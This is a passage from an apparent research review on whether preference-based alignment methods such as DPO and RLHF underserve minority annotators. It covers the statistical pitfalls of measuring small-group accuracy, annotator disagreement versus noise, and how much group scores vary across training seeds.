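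Their own method, MixDPO, changes the number β that DPO uses to convert a difference in log-probability into a predicted choice. Ordinary DPO uses one β for every comparison. MixDPO treats it as varying, because some people choose more decisively than others, and learns its distribution during training. If Δ is how much training has raised the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's, the loss for one comparison is

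$$-\ln\, \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\!\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}\right]$$

With Pythia-2.8B on PRISM, margins were higher than with ordinary DPO for the demographic groups measured, and both the micro and macro averages improved.

It is not obvious why this should help minorities. Suppose β is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, and the model is badly wrong about a vote, with Δ at −20. That vote then has about 40% less influence on the model's training than it would under ordinary DPO with β at 0.1. If the model has mostly learned the majority's preferences, the votes it gets badly wrong will include many from the minority. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that their method models how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is.

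The win rates are also less clear than the headline gain of 11.2 points suggests. In one table, Pythia-2.8B's win rate on PRISM rises from 51.1% to 62.3% with one version of MixDPO, but in an appendix table with the same nominal settings, it rises from 58.7% to 64.0%. On an older dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, that version did at least 11 points worse than DPO. GPT-4-Turbo judged all these tests.

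A more targeted design would test a model on the votes that an average could hide. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) scores each country's reward model on all of that country's PRISM comparisons, and then on only those where people's choices contradicted a global model. The second set focuses the test on disagreement, but the global model scores zero on it by construction. It also includes careless votes that contradict the global model, so improvement on it should be checked against the full test set.

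### Failure on contested items

Muhumuza and colleagues found a different kind of hidden failure in a study of hate-speech labels. They trained BERT, an older language model, on HateXplain, a dataset in which three people labelled each of about 20,000 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. They compared training on majority labels, training on vote shares, and training a separate output for each of 106 annotators and then averaging the outputs.

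| Training | All posts | Unanimous posts | Disputed posts | Disputed posts with majority label "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 69.1% | 80.1% | 57.9% | 45.4% |
| Vote shares | 69.1% | 80.2% | 57.7% | 46.2% |
| Separate outputs, averaged | 68.8% | 82.6% | 54.5% | 24.5% |

All three methods have nearly the same overall accuracy, but that score hides a gap of 22 to 28 points between accuracy on unanimous posts and accuracy on disputed ones. It also hides how badly the third method does on disputed posts that most annotators called offensive. Of the disputed posts in the test set, 43% had votes only for "hate speech" and "offensive". When the models got these posts wrong, their average confidence was 0.71 after training on majority labels, 0.65 after training on vote shares, and 0.50 with separate outputs. A platform that sent only low-confidence cases to human reviewers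 would therefore miss many errors made by the model trained on majority labels.

Muhumuza and colleagues argue that majority voting silences minority values, but this evidence is indirect. All the accuracies in the table are measured against the majority label, so a low score on disputed posts means the model often failed to predict that label. The roughly 30% of predictions that matched a minority annotator were counted as errors.

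The experiment also doesn't show whether the separate outputs served the annotators they were trained on, because the researchers averaged the outputs before scoring them. They note in their paper that averaging can obscure minority predictions that individual outputs had learned. A fairer test would score each output on its own annotator's votes.

The study offers some evidence that the disagreement was more than carelessness. Annotators had highlighted the words that justified their labels. On the posts split between "hate speech" and "offensive", 58% of pairs who chose different labels had highlighted sets of words that overlapped by at least half. These pairs seem to have focused on much the same words but disagreed about whether they amounted to hate speech. The study doesn't report whether the same people were always stricter, which would make them a lasting minority.

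### How optimization enlarges a small lead

A reward model's accuracy can also hide a later loss of minority preferences, which happens when developers train a chatbot to maximise the model's scores. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term preference collapse for when this training virtually eliminates minority preferences. In the paper's example, a reward model correctly reflects a 51–49 split. If training maximises reward with no other constraint, the chatbot always gives the answer that 51% prefer, because its reward is slightly higher.

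With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that if a share p of people prefer one of two competing responses, its probability after training is proportional to its starting probability times p raised to the power 1/β. They report that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the population's shares to a power between 10 and 100. The table applies their formula to two responses that start equally likely.

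| Share who prefer the response | Its probability at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | practically 100% |

The reward model's accuracy shows none of this because it doesn't measure the size of the majority's lead. Halpern and colleagues warn that seemingly minor errors in learning the reward model can become large once a developer optimizes against it.

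Xiao and colleagues emphasize a different cause, the starting model. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, but the starting model is nine times as likely to produce B. Even with β at 1, the trained model produces A only 14% of the time. Collapse can therefore favour the answer the majority rejects. Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of responses from two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They found that the starting model usually gave almost all the relative probability to one response in each pair, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

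They suspect that length is partly responsible, since a longer text is almost always less probable than a shorter one. A view can be worded in thousands of ways, and the chance that a chatbot expresses it is the sum of the probabilities of all those wordings. So a wording of one view may be far less likely than a wording of another, even when the chatbot expresses the two views equally often.

Both papers propose adding a reward for variety. Xiao and colleagues' version reduced their measure of mismatch between the language model and the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. They had to restrict it to responses that were reasonably likely under the starting model, because the unrestricted version made OPT-1.3B produce nonsense. Slocum and colleagues split the usual penalty into two parts, one for variety and one for staying near the starting model,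 so that developers can adjust them separately. In theory, one setting makes the proportions of the model's answers match those in the population, apart from the influence of the starting model.

In practice, Slocum and colleagues got the best results somewhere between ordinary training and proportional answers. They suggest this is partly because giving the majority some extra weight filters out mistaken votes. An enlarged majority lead is therefore a failure only to the extent that the votes against it express real preferences. The formulas also describe the result of training to the optimum, but developers often stop earlier.

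### Where groups mostly agree

If two groups like the same responses, no average can hide much. Suppose both judge the same N comparisons and the model gives everybody the same answer. Let p₁ᵢ and p₂ᵢ be the shares of each group that prefer the first response on comparison i. Then

$$|a_1 - a_2| \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |p_{1i} - p_{2i}|$$

The gap between two groups' accuracies can't exceed the average gap between their vote shares, because the model's answer on each comparison is the same for both groups. If their vote shares differ by 5 points on average, their accuracies can differ by at most 5 points. In the five-person example, the two camps differ by 100 points on 40% of comparisons, which allows the full 40-point gap. How often a good average hides a bad result for some group therefore depends on how much real groups' votes differ.

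In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare pairs of chatbots on topics of their own choosing, and ranked 28 models. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly first overall, but not in every group. A Mistral model, for example, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over.

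This looks like broad agreement across politics and ethnicity, with a moderate difference by age. But ranks are a crude measure. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small difference in votes could move one several places. Two groups could also rank the chatbots identically while disagreeing about individual answers. When Petrova and colleagues asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10% when they asked which was better overall. Perhaps most of the conversations didn't touch on contested topics. If so, the result is reassuring about everyday use but is weak evidence about the questions that divide people.

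Survey data also suggest that demographic groups overlap a great deal. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles and 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks. When language models were asked to play the same people, politics explained 60% to 69% of the variation on gender roles. Simulated groups may therefore be more sharply divided than the people they represent, which is a reason for caution about experiments that use them.

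Still, 10% can mean a large gap between groups. Suppose 66% of one group and 34% of another, equally large, answer yes to a yes-or-no question. Membership then explains about 10% of the variation, and a model that always says yes matches 66% of the first group's answers and 34% of the second's. At 1.5%, the figures are about 56% and 44%. So a model can match one group's answers much more often than another's even when the groups overlap heavily, though mainly on questions tied to identity, such as gender roles.

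The most direct challenge comes from an experiment by Kirk and colleagues. If pooled training often failed people, a model adapted to each person should do much better. The experiment compared an ordinary Llama model, a version trained with DPO on all PRISM participants' choices, and a version that also learned a description of each participant from that person's earlier ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the pooled version 4.3 points above the ordinary model and the personalized version 5.8 points above it, so personalization added about 1.5 points. In first responses, participants chose the personalized version 31.8% of the time, the pooled version 28.5% of the time, and one of the other two models the rest of the time.

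Part of the pooled version's success came from writing longer responses than the ordinary model, which most people prefer. An extra 100 characters in a first response was associated with 57% higher odds of being chosen. After the researchers adjusted for length, the pooled version's advantage shrank more than the personalized one's. The small difference between the two versions could mean that people want the same things, but it could also mean that this way of personalizing doesn't work very well.

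The 1.5-point gain is also an average, so it could mean that everybody gained slightly, or that one person in ten gained 15 points and the rest gained nothing. The experiment makes it unlikely that pooled training failed most participants in a way this method could fix, but it doesn't rule out serious failure for a few.

### What data would settle it

The studies so far show that a good average can hide a bad result, and MaxMin-RLHF demonstrates this with simulated groups. They don't show how common this is among people, because each dataset lacks information needed to measure it. PRISM records who gave each rating, but participants wrote their own prompts, so there is no direct way to compare two groups' votes on the same pair of responses. Petrova and colleagues' study has a similar problem because participants chose their own topics. HateXplain has three labels for every post but no demographic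 information.

A decisive dataset would have many members of each group judge the same comparisons, with a permanent identifier for each person. Researchers could then calculate how far the groups' votes diverge, and from that the largest gap any single-answer model could produce. They could also use the identifiers to find people who are repeatedly outvoted but don't belong to any group the researchers defined. Some participants would need to judge the same items twice so that researchers could distinguish carelessness from disagreement.

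The groups would have to be large. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* warns that thirty human respondents can't support a strong claim about a subgroup in either direction. With one yes-or-no judgment each, thirty people give a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Petrova and colleagues collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons for each of their 22 demographic groups, so larger samples are feasible.

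How often minorities get a bad result depends as much on the prompts as on the people. PRISM asked participants for conversations about values and controversies as well as ordinary ones, so it probably contains more disagreement than everyday use does. To estimate the rate in practice, researchers would need to know what share of real requests are about contested topics, and whether some groups make more of those requests than others.

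## Can minority performance be measured reliably?

The smallest groups have the least certain scores, because a score from few votes depends heavily on who happened to take part. If a model's true accuracy for a group is a, and the group casts n independent votes, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one. Suppose a model is 70% accurate for both groups, and a test set has 950 votes from the majority and 50 from a minority. The standard error is 1.5 percentage points for the majority and 6.5 for the minority. Halving it takes four times as many votes. Measuring the minority's accuracy to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes about 320 votes. When Ramesh and colleagues tested their method on five countries, China's score was based on about 31 questions,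 so at 70% accuracy its standard error would be about 8 points.

Even these figures are optimistic if the same people cast many of the votes, because one person's votes tend to reflect the same preferences, such as a dislike of long answers. Suppose 50 votes come from five people, ten each, and the model's successes on any two votes by the same person have a correlation of 0.2. The 50 votes then carry about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 11 points.

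### The worst of several noisy scores

Worst-group accuracy has a further problem. The lowest of several noisy scores often belongs to a group that was unlucky in its sample, so on average it is too low. Take ten groups, all truly at 70%, with 50 comparisons each. The lowest of ten draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard errors below the mean, so the expected worst score is

$$70\% - 1.54 \times 6.5\% \approx 60\%$$

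The expected best score is about 80%, so a researcher would typically find a 20-point gap between groups that the model serves equally well. More groups make the bias worse, and more votes per group reduce it. With every group truly at 70%, the expected worst scores are:

| Comparisons per group | 2 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66% | 60% | 58% |
| 200 | 68% | 65% | 64% |
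| 1,000 | 69% | 68% | 67% |

The bias nearly disappears when one group really is far behind the others, because the lowest score then almost always belongs to that group. When the groups are close, the bias can make a useless fix look effective. A developer who finds a group scoring 60%, retrains the model and tests it on fresh votes should expect about 70%, even if the retraining changed nothing.

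Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that six measures of difference between groups, including the gap between best and worst, all come out too large. For the variance of the groups' scores, the excess is exactly the average squared standard error, so researchers can subtract it. The bootstrap, a common way of getting error bars by resampling the observed votes many times, adds a second layer of noise about as large as the first. In simulations with 100 equally well-served groups, bootstrap intervals that should have contained the true variance 95% of the time never did, even after one correction. After correction for both layers, they contained it over 99% of the time. On census data, the ordinary intervals indicated that a classifier was better at identifying high earners of some races and ages than others, but the corrected intervals did not rule out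 equal performance for all of them.

### Intervals, pooling and groups fixed in advance

The simplest remedy is to report an interval with every group's score. The usual 95% interval is the measured accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, advise against for small tests. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies that interval for large samples.) If a model gets all 20 of a group's votes right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. In their simulations, nominal 95% intervals from 100 data points contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for a measured accuracy â is

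$$\frac{\hat a + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For 20 correct out of 20, this gives 84% to 100%.

A confidence interval for the worst group must also account for the researcher having picked that group because it scored worst. If ten groups have independent 95% intervals, there is a 40% chance that at least one interval misses its group's true score. Raising the confidence level to 99.5% cuts that chance to about 5%, but a worst score of 60% from 50 votes then has an interval from 41% to 77%.

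Pooling makes the estimates themselves less noisy. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, worked with a medical test set of 5,000 patients, of whom 620 were women over 80 and only six were Hispanic women over 80. Their regression predicts each group's score from its attributes, so the estimate for those six also draws on other Hispanic patients and other women over 80. A separate term for each exact combination lets a group depart from the pattern if its data are strong enough. This was considerably more accurate than scoring each group alone, especially for small groups. The simplest form of pooling moves every group's score towards the overall average ā:

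$$\tilde a_g = w\,a_g + (1-w)\,\bar a, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2}$$

where τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true accuracies. If τ is 5 points and the average is 70%, a group measured at 60% gets an estimate of 66% from 50 votes, or 61% from 1,000.

Pooling is a problem for egalitarians because a tiny group's score will look nearly average even if the model fails that group completely. Pooling reduces the typical estimation error across groups but increases it for unusual groups. Researchers should therefore report the raw score and the number of votes beside the pooled estimate. Wu and Bodhwani also accept pooling for sparse groups if researchers state its assumptions.

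Finally, researchers can fix the groups before they see any scores. Among 100 possible groups with 50 votes each, the lowest score will be near 54% even if every group's true score is 70%. If researchers want to discover a neglected group, they can use half of the votes to pick it out and the other half to score it. In the ten-group example, this brings the expected score back to 70%, but the standard error is larger.

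### What the datasets allow

These remedies only work if a dataset includes the right information, and five datasets that researchers use to study disagreement differ a great deal in how well they meet this condition.

| Dataset | People per item | Identities kept | Recorded about annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1 | Yes, as pseudonyms | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, English proficiency, countries of birth and residence |
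| Community Alignment | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Yes | Country, age, gender, ethnicity |
| MultiPref | 4 | Yes | Expert or crowd worker |
| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5, merged into one score | No | None |
| DICES-350 | 123 | Yes | A deliberately diverse pool |

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recorded the most about each person and recruited samples matched to the British and American censuses. But participants wrote their own prompts, so PRISM can't be used to compare two people's judgments of the same item. Researchers can calculate accuracy for each group, but the groups may differ in what they asked about as well as in what they liked. Kirk and colleagues found that some groups favoured particular topics.

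Community Alignment has both shared prompts and permanent identities, and a median of 67 comparisons per person against PRISM's 19. At 70% accuracy, the standard error for a typical person is about 6 percentage points, compared with 11 in PRISM. However, a group that makes up a tenth of the annotators supplies only about one of the ten people on a shared prompt. That is too few to measure the group's vote share on any one prompt, though its accuracy can be measured across many prompts.

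A group's score also depends on which responses its members could choose from. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), who built Community Alignment, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* and found wide differences within each country over whether responses should reflect secular or traditional values. Yet when they sampled four responses from a language model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included a traditional one. In the other sets, people who wanted a traditional answer had to pick something else, and a model could predict their picks perfectly without giving them what they wanted. Asking a single model for four responses with diverse values raised the share to 60%, and the researchers used this technique for the opening choices in Community Alignment.

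DICES-350 has the opposite strengths to PRISM. All 123 raters judged all 350 conversations, although they labelled safety instead of choosing between responses. A tenth of the pool is 12 people. The dataset records their individual views in detail, but they are a small sample of any demographic group. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used DICES-350 to show that ignoring which rater gave which rating can make evidence look stronger than it is. They simulated one model that matched the raters and another with 30% of its answers randomly altered, then tested whether 5,000 ratings were enough to distinguish the two. The p-value, roughly the chance that noise alone would produce such a difference, was 0.045 when the simulation kept the same raters across items and 0.019 when it drew raters separately for each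 item. In a dataset of toxic comments, where fixed teams labelled batches of 20, taking the teams into account raised the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. The researchers recommend using more annotators per item than the usual three to five.

None of the statistical remedies corrects for an unusual pool of participants. Dai (2026) points out in *Who is the public?* that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 American states, and doubts that researchers know how this affects who takes part. PRISM paid £9 an hour and Community Alignment between $28 and $90. An interval around a group's score therefore describes only the members who agreed to take part for the pay offered.

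### Experts against crowd workers

Experts and crowd workers both judged every MultiPref comparison, so the dataset can be used to test how much a result depends on who the annotators are. In *Whose Gold?* (August 2026), Jha avoided tie-breaking by keeping only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other. The experts and crowd workers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these comparisons, and on another 14.4% one group preferred a response while the other called a tie. The six models still ranked in the same order under either group's labels. On MT-Bench, an older set of chatbot comparisons, two other groups of annotators chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 items, and the ranking was again the same under either group's labels.

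The ranking held because reversals that help a model on some comparisons hurt it on others. Switching pools still moved the models' win rates a little, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points in the difference between two models' shifts. If two neighbouring models are d points apart, they swap places with probability Φ(−d/2.6), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. That is 6% for models 4 points apart and 35% for models 1 point apart. A larger leaderboard squeezes more models into the same range, and it has more neighbouring pairs that might swap. If the pairs are independent, the chance that at least one of K evenly spaced models changes rank is

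$$1 - \bigl[1 - \Phi(-d/2.6)\bigr]^{K-1}$$

This is close to Jha's own estimates of 28% for six models, 86% for ten and 99.97% for twenty. Even the six-model result involved some luck, because two models were 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping.

The 9.2% is weaker evidence that experts and crowd workers want different things. Suppose all four annotators came from one population that splits 80–20 on every item. Among items where both pairs are unanimous, the pairs would still choose opposite winners with probability

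$$\frac{2 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2^2}{(0.8^2 + 0.2^2)^2} \approx 11\%$$

With only two votes per pool, chance alone could produce every reversal Jha found. This could be tested by regrouping the votes into mixed pairs, each with one expert and one crowd worker, and checking whether reversals become rarer. Whatever their cause, the reversals matter for training because a reward model learns from individual labels rather than a leaderboard's averages.

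### Is dissent a value or an error?

Two papers from 2026 interpret outvoted judgments in nearly opposite ways. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of them reflect valid alternatives. For example, one person may say Malaysia became independent in 1957, when Malaya did, and another may say 1963, when the wider federation formed. In the study, 20 Malaysians judged responses to 107 prompts. Three people saw each prompt with three responses, marked each response as acceptable or not, and gave a reason. On 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three people, so picking a single winner would have discarded other acceptable responses.

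Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each judgment had been random, with an independent 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one response with majority support. The observed 79% is therefore not evidence that the acceptances followed coherent points of view. The written reasons are better evidence, but the paper presents only selected examples.

The study does suggest that losing a forced choice may not matter much. Participants accepted more than one response 70% of the time, so a person who votes for B may also be content with A. In the five-person example, 60% accuracy for the two dissenters could mean that the model chooses responses they dislike on 40 comparisons, or that it chooses their second choice of two good responses. Preference comparisons alone can't distinguish these cases.

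Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether many recorded votes express a preference at all. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a person gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One participant scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real opinion and 14 reflected opinions made up on the spot. These shares do not show how common such votes are, because the researchers selected the cases for inconsistency. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, 16.7% of ratings on reworded versions of the same request differed by more than 30 points.

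Removing the least consistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority's harm judgment on 18.6% of prompts. Removing any group of raters would reverse some judgments, so a fair baseline is the reversal rate after removing the same number at random. The less consistent half also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a bias in unreliable votes, but people who score nearly everything close to 100 have little room to contradict themselves. Filtering for consistency might therefore remove people with permissive views along with careless raters.

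Repeated questioning can help to distinguish lasting disagreement from wavering because, as Saravanan and colleagues pointed out, people in firm camps repeat their answers and waverers often don't. Suppose the five people judge one of their split comparisons again some weeks later, with the responses in the opposite order. If they were all wavering, each choosing the majority answer 60% of the time, the chance that the same three would choose it again and the same two would dissent again would be 0.6³ × 0.4², or about 3.5%. The chance of this happening on two comparisons would be about 0.1%, so a lasting difference would then be a much better explanation. Few repeats are needed when the camps are this firm, but many more would be needed if people only leaned one way.

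The repeats would also make scores fairer between groups. If members of a group give an answer other than their usual one with probability p, and these slips are random, a model with true accuracy a for that group will have a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-p) + (1-a)p$$

A model that correctly predicts 90% of people's usual answers scores 86% for a group whose members depart from their usual answers 5% of the time and 74% for one whose members do so 20% of the time. The 12-point gap comes entirely from the second group's greater inconsistency, and researchers can remove it by estimating how often each group's members depart from their usual answers.

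Repeating a question has limits even when people don't remember their first answers, because they may have changed their minds for good reasons. Repetition also cannot detect a stable difference in how people understand the task. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator takes to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both will answer consistently, and the remedy may be a clearer question rather than a more pluralistic model. Asking annotators for their reasons, as Chua and colleagues did, is a better way to find such cases.

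### Demographic labels or inferred clusters

Demographic groups are statistically useful because researchers can define them before anyone votes, but a group's average can hide low accuracy for some of its members. If a model is 50% accurate for three-tenths of a group and 80% accurate for the rest, the group's score is 71%, which would worry few developers. Wu and Bodhwani consider demographic labels most defensible for specifying and auditing whom a model serves, not for assuming that a group's members share a view.

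Grouping people by their votes can identify the badly served 30%, but it can also produce groups that reflect only chance. Suppose 100 people have no lasting differences, and each has a 60% chance of siding with the majority on each of 20 contested comparisons. By chance, the fifth who did so least often would average about 45%. A method that grouped people by these votes could present them as a neglected minority, yet on 20 new comparisons they would side with the majority about 60% of the time.

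An inferred cluster should therefore be scored only on votes that were not used to form it. Wu and Bodhwani also suggest checking that it reappears when researchers resample the data, and that it predicts new answers better than demographics or a few earlier answers do. A cluster that passes these checks is better evidence of a lasting minority than a demographic average. People still need to confirm any label, such as "traditionalists", because a cluster can predict votes well without matching a real community. Where the data allow, reporting both demographic groups and tested clusters would cover more possible failures than reporting either alone.

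### Simulated annotators

Using language models to simulate annotators from small groups can reduce random error, but it does not correct systematic errors in the simulation. Ten thousand simulated votes reduce the standard error to half a percentage point, and researchers can repeat a question without the first answer affecting the second. But suppose a simulator of the two dissenters wrongly gives the majority answer on 10 of the 40 comparisons where they disagree with the majority. The always-majority model's accuracy for them then appears to be 70% instead of 60%, however many votes are simulated.

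Jha's results suggest that such errors are biased in particular directions. Three language models acting as judges all agreed more with MultiPref's crowd workers than with its experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. Reversing the order of the two responses also reversed the judges' verdicts on 24% to 45% of items. When only the output format changed, one judge gave the same verdict on just 47% of the items tested. Together with the earlier finding that simulated groups can be more sharply divided than real ones, these results mean that the error could make a minority look better or worse served than it is.

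Simulated annotators are more useful for comparing methods under known conditions. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o choose responses according to four sets of values, trained models on those choices, and then had GPT-4o judge the models. On 120 hand-labelled comparisons, its judgements were right 86% of the time for secular and traditional values and 78% of the time for self-expression and security. Training on ordinary sets of responses barely moved the models towards the chosen values, while fine-tuning on deliberately varied sets gave win rates of roughly 70% to 90%. Because GPT-4o was the judge throughout, this is good evidence that the set of responses used for training matters, but it doesn't show that people with traditional values would prefer the resulting model.

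The experiments on MaxMin-RLHF have the same limitation. They can show that a method protects a minority whose preferences match the simulator's description, but not how well it would serve actual people. Wu and Bodhwani add that researchers can't learn how many people hold each view by generating many distinct personas. A simulation can help researchers decide which groups and questions to study and how many votes to collect, but the minority's score has to come from its members.

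## Do the results hold when training is repeated?

A minority's score describes only one trained model, even if it is based on thousands of that minority's votes. A method that seemed to serve the minority well may have done so only because of the random seed. Few papers on pluralistic alignment check how much each group's score varies between training runs, so some of the best evidence comes from related fields such as speech recognition.

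### Four meanings of "stability"

The usual measure of how well a result repeats is its spread across seeds. If S training runs give accuracies a₁ to a_S with mean ā, the spread is their standard deviation:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{S-1}\sum_{k=1}^{S}(a_k-\bar a)^2}$$

Five runs with minority accuracies of 56%, 59%, 60%, 61% and 64% have a mean of 60% and a spread of 2.9 points.

Drift is the change in accuracy within one training run. If a⁽ᵗ⁾ is the accuracy after t epochs (passes through the training data), the drift over T epochs is a⁽ᵀ⁾ − a⁽¹⁾. A run whose minority accuracy goes from 66% to 63% to 60% has a drift of −6 points. If every seed produces these same accuracies, the spread across seeds is zero. FGD-Align's epoch curves measure drift, so they can't support a claim about repeated training.

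Individual predictions can also flip between runs while the average stays put. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, measure this with consistency, the share of test items on which two runs A and B agree:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f_i^A = f_i^B]$$

Suppose two training runs on the five-person example both agree with the dissenters on 10 of the 40 split comparisons, but the two sets of 10 don't overlap. Both runs have a minority accuracy of 70%, yet they give opposite answers on 20 of the 100 comparisons. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, on a set of yes-or-no questions with five random seeds. The spread in accuracy was only 0.24 points, but two runs gave different answers to about 5% of the questions on average.

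Sensitivity to rewording needs no second training run at all. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) calls a reward model unstable on a comparison if some change of wording that keeps the meaning, and leaves people's preference as it was, reverses the model's preference:

$$r(x,y_w) > r(x,y_l) \quad\text{but}\quad r(\tilde x,\tilde y_w) < r(\tilde x,\tilde y_l)$$

Here y_w is the response people prefer, and the tildes mark the reworded versions. In one test, GPT-4o swaps words for synonyms until the preference flips. In another, the researchers add a warning to the better response and a reassurance to the worse one, though it is debatable whether that keeps the meaning. The same rewording could cause the same error after every training run, and the spread across seeds would not reveal it.

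### Why group scores vary more than averages

The most thorough study of this is from 2023 and concerns small networks. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 units, mainly to predict from American census data whether a person has a high income. They measured the gap between women and men with a score called average odds:

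$$\text{AO} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(|\text{TPR}_w - \text{TPR}_m| + |\text{FPR}_w - \text{FPR}_m|\bigr)$$

TPR is the share of high earners the model identifies, and FPR is the share of everyone else it wrongly marks as high earners. If the model identifies 60% of high-earning women and 70% of high-earning men, and wrongly marks 6% of other women and 12% of other men, the score is 8 points.

The researchers trained three sets of 50 networks. Both the starting weights and the data order varied in the first set, only the starting weights in the second, and only the data order in the third. The gap between women and men varied far more than overall performance did. It varied about as much when only the data order changed as when both changed, and much less when only the starting weights changed.

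Tracking the gap from epoch 100 to epoch 300 confirmed this. In runs that shared a data order, the gaps rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.94, even though the runs started from different weights. In runs that shared starting weights but not a data order, the correlation was 0.04. The pattern was nearly the same for predicting employment and for recognising smiles in photographs. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, weakened the pattern a little.

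Data order matters because the latest updates have a large influence and predictions for small groups are the least stable. High-earning women, the smallest category in the income data, were almost twice as likely as people in any other category to have their prediction change at least once after epoch 100. Because there were few of them, these changes barely affected the overall score.

To test the influence of recent updates, Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 saved models from different runs and epochs and trained them all further on the same sequence of batches. The models' gaps quickly converged, regardless of their earlier training. The researchers could also control the gap by changing the order of the data. When they arranged the final batches to have equal numbers of high-earning and other women, one extra epoch reduced the gap about as much as established methods for reducing bias.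 An order chosen to widen the gap did so even in models trained with those methods.

A lucky data order can therefore make a method look successful. If minority accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points across runs, the best of five runs will typically score about 3.5 points above the average, so a researcher who publishes only that run overstates the method's minority accuracy by about 3.5 points.

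These small networks, trained for 300 epochs, are very different from chatbots, but Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found a similar pattern in a 2-billion-parameter language model that transcribes speech. They fine-tuned it six times on 460 hours of audiobooks, changing only the seed. On new recordings of the same kind, the six models' error rates differed by at most 0.04 points. On a separate test set, error rates for Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate, differed by up to 4.68 points, which a developer who tested only on the familiar recordings would have missed.

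All six runs started from the same weights, so the seed could affect training only through data order and dropout. With dropout off, 78% of the spread in the gap between ethnic groups remained, which is consistent with data order being the main cause here too. But when the researchers also varied how much the model compressed the audio, compression explained about 90% of the variation in the gaps by gender and age, and the seed explained less than 10%. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech also reduced the seed's influence on most measures.

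### Can one run stand in for many?

Training a large model dozens of times is expensive, so Ganesh and colleagues proposed measuring variation across the epochs of a single run instead. If the latest data order largely determines the gap, and the order changes every epoch, then the gap should vary about as much between successive epochs as between separate runs. They compared the gaps in 200 runs with the gaps at 200 epochs of a single run and found no significant difference (p = 0.712) using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution.

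The researchers describe this p-value as the probability that the two distributions are the same, which is not what a p-value measures. With samples of this size, the test reliably detects only fairly large differences. But the two cumulative distributions never differed by more than 7 percentage points, so the shortcut worked well for these networks.

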